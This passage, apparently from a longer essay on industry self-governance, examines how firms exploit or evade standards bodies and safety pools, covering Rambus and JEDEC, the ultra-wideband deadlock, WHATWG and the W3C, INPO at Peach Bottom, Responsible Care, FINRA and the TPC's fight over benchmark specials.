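Warner accounted for 18 to 20% of American DVD sales, according to Reuters' *Warner Bros. to Back Blu-ray DVD Format Exclusively* (2008). Warner's decision left five major studios with Blu-ray and two with HD DVD, according to ABC News' *Is HD-DVD Dead?*. If Warner had chosen HD DVD instead, Blu-ray would have led by only four to three. On 19 February, 46 days after Warner's announcement, Toshiba said it would stop making HD DVD players. Its president, Atsutoshi Nishida, blamed Warner's decision, according to Stereophile's *Blu-ray the Winner*. If the reported $150 million was accurate, it had bought HD DVD the exclusive support of two studios for six months.

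Blu-ray was already ahead, and the retailer Target stocked only Blu-ray players, so it might have won without Warner, though the contest would probably have lasted longer. Warner could end it because it sold films and mainly wanted one format that customers would trust. Similarly, AT&T could probably have ended the contest over Unix in 1988 by joining the Open Software Foundation, but it would have had to give up its chance to own the standard.

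## How did members undermine standards bodies from inside?

The Unix and video disc makers fought from rival alliances, but firms can also fight inside a single standards body. A member can hide a patent, block a vote or take its proposal to another body.

### From proposal to standard

Most industrial standards come from private committees whose members work towards consensus, and firms then adopt the result voluntarily. Yates and Murphy, who study the history of standards, trace this procedure to the engineering societies of the late nineteenth century. At the IEEE, a task group chooses among members' proposals and writes a draft. The larger working group votes on the draft, then a wider pool of voters does, and a board gives final approval.

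Most standards bodies require participants to disclose, before a standard is adopted, any patents or patent applications essential to it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Electronic Communications & IT* (2010). The owners must also promise to license those patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

A member can exploit any of these steps. It can propose a technology without mentioning that it owns the patent. A minority can hold out for concessions during the vote. A member can also promise "reasonable" royalties, a term vague enough to let it argue about the price later.

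A patent owner can charge more once companies have built a standard that uses its patent into their products. Suppose a patented circuit saves chip makers 10 cents a chip compared with the best free alternative. Before the standards body votes to adopt the circuit, they would pay at most 10 cents a chip for it. Once they have designed their products around it, switching might cost another 50 cents a chip, so the owner can charge up to 60 cents. Economists call this hold-up, and disclosure rules are meant to prevent it.

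### Rambus and the memory makers

Two professors founded Rambus in 1990 to license their design for faster computer memory. It made no chips. In February 1992 it joined JEDEC, where memory makers and their customers agreed on standards. At the time, a JEDEC committee was working on a new standard called SDRAM.

Rambus had applied for a patent in April 1990 with 150 claims, the numbered statements that define what a patent covers. None of them covered SDRAM, but US law let Rambus add claims later and keep the 1990 filing date, as long as its original description supported them. Rambus could therefore watch what the committee was choosing and write new claims to match.

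In the 2006 US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opinion *In the Matter of Rambus, Inc*, Pamela Jones Harbour used Rambus's emails and its lawyers' notes to reconstruct what the company did.

| Date | Inside Rambus | In front of JEDEC |
|---|---|---|
| March 1992 | Its lawyer warned that it might lose the right to enforce its patents if it gave JEDEC the impression that it wouldn't, and that silence was less risky | It had joined the month before |
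| May 1992 | The chief executive called a meeting about which patents SDRAM infringed and which claims to add | Its representative, Richard Crisp, shook his head when the chairman asked if he wanted to comment on possible patents |
| June–July 1992 | It planned to file more claims and then ask SDRAM makers for fees | It voted against part of the proposal for technical reasons and mentioned no patents |
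| May 1993 | It filed an amendment that one of its engineers described as directed against SDRAM | JEDEC approved SDRAM a week later |
| September 1993 | It was working on claims against future versions too | It disclosed one patent, which covered neither SDRAM nor its successor |
| October 1995 | It added claims on a circuit that keeps a chip in step with the computer's clock | A week later, it received a JEDEC survey about such circuits and didn't respond |
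| June 1996 | It believed that one of its new patents covered a technology under discussion | It left, and sent JEDEC a list of its patents that omitted that one |

The SDRAM standard included two technologies that Rambus later said it owned. One lets the user set how long a chip waits before it delivers data, and the other lets the user set how much data it sends at a time. JEDEC's next standard, DDR, kept both and added two more, a clock circuit and a way to transfer data twice in each clock cycle. The committee adopted DDR in March 1998.

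In February 1997 Rambus's chief executive told colleagues not to let customers know that DDR might infringe the company's patents, because it would have more leverage later. In 1999 Rambus began asking manufacturers for royalties, and in January 2000 it sued Hitachi. By that November, companies with more than 40% of the market for these chips had taken licences.

JEDEC had disciplined other members for similar behaviour. In 1993 it learned that Texas Instruments was trying to enforce an undisclosed patent on a technology in an existing standard. The committee voted to withdraw the standard, and relented only after the company gave satisfactory licensing promises. JEDEC had less leverage over Rambus, which earned its money from royalties and had already left, than over Texas Instruments, which made memory chips and had to keep working with the other members.

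Such a long delay also makes cooperation much harder to sustain. In the repeated game with *T* = 5, the threshold for cooperation rises to about 0.91 if a defection stays hidden for seven periods, which is roughly the number of years between when Rambus joined and when it made its first demands.

### Did Rambus break the rules?

In July 2006, the FTC's commissioners voted 5–0 that Rambus had deceived JEDEC, overturning a 2004 ruling in which one of the agency's own judges had dismissed the case. About 30 industry witnesses from outside Rambus had testified. People from Micron, Intel and Hewlett-Packard said that members had to disclose patent applications as well as patents, and some thought this included planned amendments.

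Crisp knew what other members thought of such conduct. In December 1995 he wrote to Rambus executives that it was unacceptable to keep a patent secret while proposing a standard that needed it, and then "stick it to them later". He named two companies that had done this and said he wasn't aware of Rambus doing so or planning to. By then he had been helping to direct Rambus's patent claims at JEDEC's work for more than three years. He may have seen a difference between proposing a technology and staying silent while others proposed it.

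In 2003, a federal appeals court overturned a fraud verdict against Rambus and faulted JEDEC's patent policy for a "staggering lack of defining details", according to the ruling on Justia. Rambus had sued the chip maker Infineon, and the jury had found that Rambus committed fraud by concealing its patents. In the court's view, members had to disclose only patents and pending claims that others would reasonably need a licence for, and didn't have to reveal plans to write new claims.

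The court then compared the SDRAM standard with the patent claims that Rambus had pending while it was a member, and found that none of them covered it. For example, several required a type of shared data connection that SDRAM didn't have. Rambus had apparently believed that it was hiding claims on SDRAM, but the court held that this mistaken belief didn't create a duty to disclose. The court also noted that more than 50 companies had disclosed only 60 patents and five applications between them, which would be surprising if they all thought the duty was broad.

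Differences in the standard of proof and the evidence help reconcile the two decisions. Infineon had to prove fraud by clear and convincing evidence, while the FTC only had to show that deception was more likely than not. The FTC also had many more industry witnesses. The emails are strong evidence that Rambus meant to conceal information from JEDEC, but much weaker evidence that it broke a written rule.

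The FTC's case failed for a different reason. In *Rambus Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* (2008), the D.C. Circuit overturned the FTC's decision because the agency hadn't shown that the deception harmed competition. The FTC argued that if Rambus had disclosed its patents, JEDEC would have either chosen other technologies or demanded a promise of reasonable royalties, but it couldn't say which. The court assumed the first would count as harm to competition. But if JEDEC would have chosen the same technologies anyway, Rambus's silence only helped it charge more for a monopoly it would have had lawfully, which US antitrust law doesn't by itself forbid.

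The FTC had weakened its own position a year earlier by refusing, for lack of evidence that JEDEC would have chosen something else, to make Rambus license its patents for free. Instead it capped royalties at 0.25% for SDRAM and 0.5% for DDR for three years, and banned them after that. The D.C. Circuit threw out these limits too, and doubted that competitors would have agreed to reveal unfiled patent claims, which they would normally guard as trade secrets.

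There is some evidence that JEDEC would have changed course. In May 1995 Crisp advised against alerting members to a problem that they could "easily work around". But he wrote this in a report on a meeting that covered another memory design, SyncLink, so it may not apply to SDRAM or DDR. In 2009 the Supreme Court declined the FTC's request to review the case.

The European Commission reached a settlement with Rambus that December. Rambus agreed to charge no royalties on SDRAM and DDR and at most 1.5% on the next two generations, worldwide for five years, according to the Commission's *Antitrust* announcement. It had been charging 3.5% for DDR. Memory sales exceeded $34 billion in 2008, so each percentage point across the whole market would have been worth about $340 million a year. The Commission made no finding of liability and imposed no fine, as Rambus (2009) pointed out. The settlement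 gave manufacturers better terms on the older chips than the FTC had ordered, but it came ten years after Rambus's first demands.

### The ultra-wideband deadlock

Rambus's silence did its damage after JEDEC had agreed on a standard, but two camps at the IEEE prevented agreement on a standard for ultra-wideband radio, which sends data over short distances by spreading a weak signal across a wide range of frequencies. The 802.15.3a task group began work in 2003 on a version that would carry up to 480 megabits per second.

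The chip maker Freescale backed one design, and the WiMedia Alliance, a group led by Intel, backed the other, according to Mannion (2006), in *Ultrawideband task group agrees to disagree*. A proposal needed 75% of the vote to advance. If 60 out of 100 voters prefer one design, the other 40 can block it but can't pass their own. The task group kept voting for three years, and neither proposal reached 75%.

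Patents seem to have made a compromise harder. When the chairman asked in March 2004 whether anyone had a licensing promise to offer, nobody replied, according to the IEEE minutes (2004). The company Pulse~LINK proposed a way to support both designs, but neither camp would compromise. Microwave Journal's *UWB standardization collapses* attributes the collapse to a dispute over intellectual property.

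On 19 January 2006, 94.7% of the group voted to disband, and the working group above it agreed unanimously. The working group told the IEEE (2006) that the camps would compete in the market, and that regulation and demand were too uncertain for a standard. It added that if one design survived, the IEEE could return to it in a year or two.

The voting rule alone can't explain the failure. A sister group, 802.15.4a, was writing a standard for slower ultra-wideband devices under the same working group. Its draft included two optional radio designs and passed by 158 votes to 19, or 89% excluding abstentions. The IEEE approved it in March 2007. Including both options is an easy way to win votes, but a device built for one option may not be able to communicate with one built for the other.

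*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) models this kind of deadlock as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in. Suppose a camp earns 10 if its own design wins and 4 if the other does, and loses 1 for each month of delay. Waiting another month is worth it if the other camp has at least a one-in-six chance of giving in that month, because the gain would be 6. If both camps give in at that rate, the fight lasts about three months on average, and each camp's expected payoff is 4, the same as if it had given in on the first day. Tossing a coin at the start would have given each an expected 7.

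A coin toss is as likely to pick the worse design as the better one, though. The camp with the better design may have more reason to hold out, so delay can help to select that design. Farrell and Simcoe find that either method can work better. A neutral person with the power to break the tie can improve on both methods, even without knowing which design is better.

Agreement takes longer when the winner stands to earn more. If royalties raise the winner's earnings from 10 to 16, the average delay in the example doubles to six months. Timothy Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) looks for this effect at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards that run the internet. Between 1993 and 2003, as companies moved onto what had been a largely academic network, the typical time to reach agreement at the IETF roughly doubled, to more than a year.

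Standards might also have slowed because the technology was getting harder. To separate the two causes, Simcoe compared official standards with documents that the IETF published without endorsing as standards, which firms have less reason to fight over. He used the email addresses in each committee's discussions to measure how much companies took part. Where they took part more, official standards progressed more slowly relative to the other documents. He concluded that conflict over who would gain explained part of the slowdown. The comparison is a good one, but companies may also have been drawn to the standards that were technically hardest to settle.

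### Picking a friendlier body

A firm stuck in one standards body can try another. In August 2005, five months before the IEEE group disbanded, WiMedia turned to a European standards body, now called Ecma International, as eWeek reported.

*A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyzes how a technology's sponsor would choose among standards bodies. Some bodies care mostly about users, while others are more sympathetic to sponsors. A lenient body is more likely to approve a technology, but users learn less from its approval. The sponsor therefore wants the most lenient body whose approval will still persuade users.

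For example, suppose users score a technology by adding its known merits to a hidden quality that is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10. They adopt it if they expect the total to be at least zero. If the known merits are −2, users need to expect a hidden quality of at least 2. A body that rejects anything with a hidden quality below −6 is just strict enough, because the average hidden quality of what it approves is 2. It approves the technology 80% of the time. If the known merits are −6, the sponsor needs a body that rejects anything with a hidden quality below 2, and the chance of approval falls to 40%.

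The sponsor can also make concessions, such as lower royalties. In the first case, a concession worth 1 to users would let the sponsor choose a more lenient body and raise its chance of approval from 80% to 90%. In the working-paper version, Lerner and Tirole find that a sponsor with only a few bodies to choose from has to concede more than it would like, so more choice weakens the users' position.

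*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) compared these predictions with the rules of actual standards bodies. As predicted, bodies that favoured sponsors demanded fewer concessions. Sponsors also tended to bring them better standards, which fits the model because a strong technology can persuade users without a strict body's approval. A firm that chooses a lenient body is therefore not always hiding a weakness in its technology.

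The same study found that bodies requiring free licences tended to have weaker disclosure rules. This makes sense because a hidden patent is much less dangerous if its owner can't charge for it.

### How the browser makers left and came back

Browser makers went further and created a body of their own. In 2004 Mozilla and Opera wanted the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) to extend HTML, the language of web pages, to work better for applications. The W3C turned them down because it planned to move to a stricter language, XHTML. Mozilla, Opera and Apple then formed the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG) and did the work there. They kept their W3C membership, so this was a partial exit.

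WHATWG moved faster, and in October 2006 the W3C agreed to work with it on what became HTML5. The W3C closed its XHTML 2 group in 2009. But in 2012 the two bodies divided the editing and then published separate versions, according to Pulse 2.0's *W3C And WHATWG Agree To Collaborate On A Single Version Of HTML* (2019).

In April 2018 the browser makers Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, by then the members of WHATWG, all opposed the W3C's plan to approve a new version of the DOM, the standard for how programs read and change a web page. The W3C had hundreds of other members, but a web standard has little effect unless browsers follow it. *Browser vendors win war with W3C over HTML and DOM standards* reports that the version went no further and no current browser adopted it.

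The W3C and WHATWG signed an agreement on 28 May 2019. WHATWG would maintain a single version of HTML and of the DOM, and the W3C would help develop them there and endorse snapshots as its own recommendations. The W3C said that having two competing versions was generally harmful. The agreement was closer to the W3C joining the browser makers than to the browser makers returning to the W3C, but WHATWG had also made concessions. It had adopted a patent policy and working methods closer to the W3C's before talks began in December 2017. An update from the W3C (2021) extended the arrangement to more specifications.

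## Do safety pools hold when one firm's accident hurts them all?

The browser makers could leave the W3C and write web standards elsewhere, but a nuclear operator can't escape the damage another operator's accident does to the whole industry. The American nuclear and chemical industries both set up safety bodies after disasters, and the nuclear one gained far more influence over its members.

Firms can underspend on safety even when one firm's accident hurts them all. Suppose an industry has ten firms, and an accident at any of them costs each firm $100 million. One firm could spend $8 million to cut its own chance of an accident by five percentage points. That would save it only $5 million on average, so it has no reason to spend the money, even though the other nine would save $45 million between them. The other nine have good reason to watch that firm, but they also need a way to make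 carelessness cost it at least another $3 million.

The table compares the two bodies with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers and is the model for the AI standards body that three frontier labs were exploring.

| | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | Responsible Care, before 2002 | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Every US utility with a nuclear plant | About 180 chemical companies | More than 3,000 brokerage firms |
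| Why they belong | Voluntary, with pressure from insurers and other utilities | Their trade association requires it | Federal law requires it |
| Who checks them | INPO staff and people from other utilities | The companies themselves, with some peer review from 1996 | FINRA's examiners |
| Strongest penalty | A bad report to directors, insurers and the regulator | Expulsion, which the association had never used | Fines and expulsion from the business |
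| Government agency behind it | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | None that enforced its codes | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |

### How INPO inspects and rates a plant

When utilities set up INPO after the Three Mile Island accident, its first chief executive was a retired admiral from the nuclear navy, which had an excellent safety record, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*.

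An INPO team, which includes experienced staff from other utilities, visits a plant to watch how people run and maintain it, and compares what it sees with written performance objectives. It then presents its findings to the company's chief executive at an exit meeting. INPO also gives the plant an overall rating, and in the 1980s the worst was 5. A plant with a poor rating could expect a follow-up visit and an early re-inspection.

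INPO shares its ratings with the other utilities but not with the public. Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO, describes annual meetings where INPO's president showed the chief executives one another's ratings. A chief executive with a bad plant therefore had to face the people whose businesses the plant put at risk.

*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, as saying that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". A former NRC official said that the agency has in effect delegated some of its authority over training programmes to INPO. Insurers also refer to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

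### Peach Bottom

The hardest test of this system in the 1980s was Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania run by Philadelphia Electric. INPO found clear signs of decline there in December 1984 and told the company's two top executives. A year later it gave the plant a rating of 5. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that standards were "unacceptably low", and wrote again after Everett's managers reacted defensively. In April 1986 Pate met the two executives privately. The rating improved from 5 to 4 that autumn.

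The NRC also criticised the plant's management in a June 1986 report, and its chairman met Everett that November. But the plant kept running until 31 March 1987, when the NRC shut it down because operators had been sleeping on shift.

The NRC learned this from six General Electric engineers whom Philadelphia Electric had hired to make the operators more professional. They went to the NRC after complaints to management achieved nothing. INPO had been right about the plant for more than two years but had been unable to make the company act.

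After the shutdown, INPO became much tougher. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of directors that the company's approach to running nuclear plants hadn't changed and probably wouldn't. In September INPO gave the plant another 5. The company refused to let INPO see interviews from its internal investigation, but handed them over when Pate insisted. They made a stack of paper seven inches thick and included an account of everyone in the control room being asleep at once.

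On 11 January 1988 Pate wrote to the directors that the problems came from headquarters. The company had removed operators, supervisors and the plant manager, but apparently had not held anyone in the corporate organisation accountable. He also asked the company to send his letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Philadelphia Electric's president, John Austin, forwarded it to the NRC on 29 January. Austin (1988) wrote in his covering letter that Pate's letter raised "no new substantive issues". Austin resigned five days later, and Everett retired in April, according to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert.

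The NRC proposed to fine the company $1.25 million, far less than the shutdown cost. A company spokesman put that cost at roughly $300 million by the time the NRC approved a restart in April 1989. The co-owners, who were also losing power from the plant, sued Philadelphia Electric for damages.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) mentions a case in which INPO revealed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which then inspected the plant and ordered a shutdown. If the plant was Peach Bottom, Pate's chronology differs, putting the shutdown more than nine months before he asked for his report to go to the NRC. INPO helped to force out the executives, but only after the NRC had made their position very expensive.

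INPO's overall effect on safety is hard to measure. Camacho cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and linked its work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. But every nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, and the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. INPO and the NRC also both missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through most of the thickness of the reactor's steel lid.

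### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls found that only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. The industry's main trade association responded in the late 1980s with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

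Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, covering matters such as pollution, plant safety and the transport of chemicals. The codes specified procedures but set no targets for results. As King and Lenox point out, a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members described its approach to enforcement as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

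In 1992 a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, called 192 member plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58% responded and that 17% of those answered every question, about one in ten of the plants called. The association introduced peer reviews in 1996. When the group repeated the test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were able and willing to provide the information.

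### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because the US government publishes what each factory reports about its toxic releases. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, 130 of which took part in the programme in 1990. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size and line of business, and scored each plant by how far its pollution was above or below that amount.

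Firms that polluted more than was typical for their line of business were more likely to join. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where the standard deviation across firms was 0.8. After 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their pollution rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by less than 2.

Members may have improved more slowly because the firms that joined were those that found pollution hardest to cut, not because the programme made them worse. King and Lenox therefore also compared each firm with itself over time, and the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. But that test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it might have missed a real effect.

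Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) dealt with this problem in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company. Dow's Louisiana plant is then more likely to be in the programme, but Dow has no direct reason to change how much that plant pollutes. The method fails if Dow uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant as well.

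Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 to estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel roughly four years of progress. The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found a rise of 7 to 9% in air pollution per employee under some assumptions and no clear effect under others. None of these studies found that membership reduced pollution on average.

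King and Lenox suggest that a safety programme could make pollution worse by making dirty companies that join look much like clean ones. The dirty companies would then face less outside pressure and could put less effort into cleaning up.

The programme did much better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction. Matching members with similar non-members lowered the estimate to 0.66 accidents, but even that would save $180 million a year.

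### The move to outside certification

In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King recounts that the industry resisted his findings at first but then responded constructively, changing the programme's leadership, bringing in outside checks and designing a way to discipline companies that didn't comply. Terry Yosie, the vice president of Responsible Care, told the Duke Chronicle in 2002 that a modern management system had replaced the old codes (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*). From 2005 every member needed a certificate from an independent auditor, renewed every three years.

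Critics had asked for third-party certification, but it seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with those of other companies, 821 in all, between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

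One likely reason is that the auditors certified management practices, and a company could have all the right procedures and still release as much as before. There may also have been less room to reduce accidents. Li and her colleagues suggested in their 2014 draft that companies already had enough reason of their own to follow the safety rules.

The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that its members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. It gives no comparison with non-members for that figure. According to its *Protecting the Environment*, the association does not independently verify the data its members submit.

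### How FINRA governs brokers

Congress solved FINRA's holdout problem by law. FINRA's predecessor began in 1939 as a voluntary association, and for decades brokers could stay out and have the SEC regulate them directly. In 1983 Congress ended that option for nearly all firms that deal with the public. The association became FINRA in 2007, when it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

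FINRA writes rules, examines firms and brings disciplinary cases. It can fine or expel a firm and bar a person from working for any member, which in practice ends that person's career as a broker. It imposed its largest fine, $57 million, on the trading app Robinhood in 2021. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, inspects its work, and hears appeals from firms and people FINRA has punished. They can then appeal the SEC's decision to a federal court.

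Even so, FINRA's punishments have limits. In *Fiero v. FINRA* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA couldn't sue to collect its fines. Brokers still have to pay if they want to stay in the business, but those who have already left can often ignore the fines. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), another appeals court stopped FINRA from using a fast-track procedure to expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision, because the judges thought a private body probably couldn't put a company out of business on its own authority.

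Bans are also rarer than one might expect. Egan, Matvos and Seru used FINRA's public records on every American financial adviser from 2005 to 2015 in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019). About 7% had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year. Many of these records are settled customer complaints, so not all of them describe conduct that deserved a ban. But the rate of repeat offending suggests that FINRA and its members were too lenient.

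FINRA has missed large frauds as well. Its own 2009 review found that it had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's $7 billion scheme from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. Staff held back partly because they doubted that Stanford's certificates of deposit were securities and therefore within FINRA's authority.

### Why did the nuclear pool have more power?

Nuclear and chemical companies both feared that one bad firm would ruin the rest, so that fear can't fully explain why their results differed. It may have been stronger for nuclear operators, since they need the government's permission to run. There were also fewer of them, and regulation limited competition between them, so a utility lost little by showing another how it ran its plant. Chemical companies could protect their reputation through public relations without changing how they ran their factories.

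Responsible Care may have done better on accidents than on pollution because accidents are more visible. An explosion is sudden, and everyone knows whose plant it was. Extra emissions are easy to miss, even though the government publishes them. But an explosion also wrecks the company's own equipment, which gives the company more reason to prevent one whether or not its competitors are watching. The studies can't separate these two explanations.

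INPO and Responsible Care differed most clearly in what happened after someone found a problem. INPO's inspectors had little effect on Philadelphia Electric's executives until the NRC closed the plant, and Responsible Care's auditors had no measurable effect after 2005. Good inspectors were not enough in either case, but INPO could at least take its findings to the NRC, which could stop a company from earning money. Rees calls the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

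An outside backstop can also weaken. Camacho reports that the NRC plans to reduce plant inspections, and that Nieh has defended the cuts partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If INPO's influence depends on the NRC, fewer inspections could weaken that culture.

INPO also faces possible holdouts for the first time in decades. In April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a government programme to build new reactors quickly had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the NRC had decided how to oversee very small reactors. In July TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO itself, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). An established utility has a lot to lose from an accident at a start-up's reactor, but it has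 no plant-sharing agreement or common insurer through which to press the start-up to join.

### Did secrecy help?

INPO's defenders argue that confidentiality makes people more candid. A plant manager who expects a mistake to end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit may not report it, and then no other plant can learn from it. This is plausible, and INPO's field notes from Peach Bottom were blunt.

But secrecy also protected the executives who ignored those notes. Pate's chronology lists no briefing of the company's directors until August 1987, more than two and a half years after the first serious warning. The insurer had a right to INPO's evaluations from November 1984, but the chronology lists no action by the insurer before the shutdown. In September 1988, Pennsylvania's governor had to order the company and INPO to release their files, and the state got access only after an agreement the following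 February.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care program based its reports on what companies said about themselves. Outsiders discovered the program's failure on pollution because the government had made every large plant publish its emissions. Nobody outside the nuclear industry can check INPO's ratings in the same way.

The details people are afraid to share are mostly in the inspectors' notes, while directors and regulators mainly need to know that a plant has failed. INPO could have kept the notes private and still sent every rating of 5 directly to the company's directors and the NRC. Both would then have heard about the problem at Peach Bottom in January 1986, fourteen months before the shutdown.

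## Can rivals run a fair test of their own products?

INPO keeps its plant ratings secret, but companies that sell competing products often want a test whose results they can advertise. Each seller publishes figures that make its own product look good, and if buyers stop believing these figures, the company with the best product loses most. *The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC)* (Buggert, Nambiar and colleagues, 2009) adds that a common test lets customers compare vendors without paying for their own tests.

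A company that has agreed to such a test can still undermine it. It can tune its product to raise the score without improving the customer's experience. It can run the test many times and publish only the best result. It can also withhold its product from a tester, or get its rivals to do the same. Buyers could treat a missing score as a bad one, which would push every company with a decent product to publish. But this works poorly when tests are expensive, because a company with a bad result can claim the test cost too much to run.

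### The database vendors

In the mid-1980s, computer and database vendors competed over how many transactions their systems could process per second. Many used TP1, an IBM test modelled on cash machines. *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998), the Transaction Processing Performance Council's own history, describes two flaws. TP1 left out the network and the people at the terminals, which inflated the scores, and nobody supervised the vendors who ran it.

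In 1985 the computer scientist Jim Gray published a stricter test called DebitCredit. He wrote most of the paper but signed it "Anon et al", according to the TPC. His test covered the whole system and required 95% of transactions to finish within a second. Vendors also had to state the full price, including five years of maintenance. Many of them dropped the requirements that hurt their scores and advertised the results anyway.

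Omri Serlin, an industry analyst, persuaded eight companies to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) in August 1988. Its first benchmark, TPC-A, came out the following year and was based on DebitCredit. Vendors had to publish a full report on each test, and rivals soon began to complain about what they read. The council had nobody to judge the complaints, so during 1990 and 1991 it gave that job to a technical board. The board investigates and makes a recommendation, and then all the members vote. If they find a serious breach, the council removes the result.

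Members could also influence what the tests measured. Some companies that sold only servers or database software wanted a benchmark that left out the network and terminals. Opponents said this would make systems look faster and cheaper than they were. The council published the benchmark, TPC-B, in August 1990.

The best TPC-A score eventually rose from 33 transactions per second to 3,692. Shanley doesn't believe real performance improved nearly that much. The first results came from poorly optimised systems, and vendors later learned from one another how to tune for the test. But they also used the test to find and fix faults that slowed their products, so some of the tuning helped customers.

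In April 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding an option called discrete transactions to its database only to raise its TPC-A scores. People in the industry call such a feature a benchmark special. Oracle replied that it had followed the specification, which didn't mention benchmark specials. Shanley thinks Oracle had a point. The rules required vendors to test software they sold, but a vendor could hide a special component in a commercial product and switch it on only for the test.

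The council never ruled on Oracle's option. In September 1993 it banned anything that had no real-world use and served mainly to improve a TPC score. When the ban took effect for TPC-A in June 1994, Oracle chose not to test its option against the new rule. It withdrew all its results by October but remained a member.

Like JEDEC in its dispute with Rambus, the council had relied on an unwritten understanding. Oracle probably had more reason than Rambus to accept a new rule, because it still wanted to use its scores to sell databases.

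The council also began to certify auditors, who had to approve every result before a vendor could publish it. Until then, the council could act only after a vendor had advertised a misleading score. Shanley says the auditors stopped most of the bad results, though as the council's historian he isn't a neutral judge.

### NSS Labs and the security vendors

NSS Labs, a Texas company, tested security software and published the results whether or not the vendors liked them. In 2017 it gave CrowdStrike's Falcon a "caution" rating. CrowdStrike said the test was faulty and incomplete and asked a court to block the report. The judge refused, TechTarget reported, and NSS published it. NSS later tested Falcon again with copies it got through a reseller, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'*.

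Vendors and testing labs both belonged to the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), but the vendors outnumbered the labs, according to Schwabe's *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO*. AMTSO's members voted to adopt a standard for how labs should run tests. NSS, which opposed the standard, sued AMTSO, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET in September 2018.

NSS alleged that the vendors had agreed to allow only labs that followed the standard to test their products. The complaint also alleged that the vendors had threatened not to do business with labs that voted against the standard, as reported in Competition Policy International's *NSS Labs files antitrust suit against multiple cybersecurity vendors*. The standard was formally voluntary, so the case depended on whether the vendors were enforcing it through a boycott.

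CrowdStrike settled separately, in a deal that required NSS to retract its results for Falcon, admit that they were incomplete and apologise. The retraction supports the vendors' view that testing labs needed standards, but it doesn't show whether the vendors had organised a boycott.

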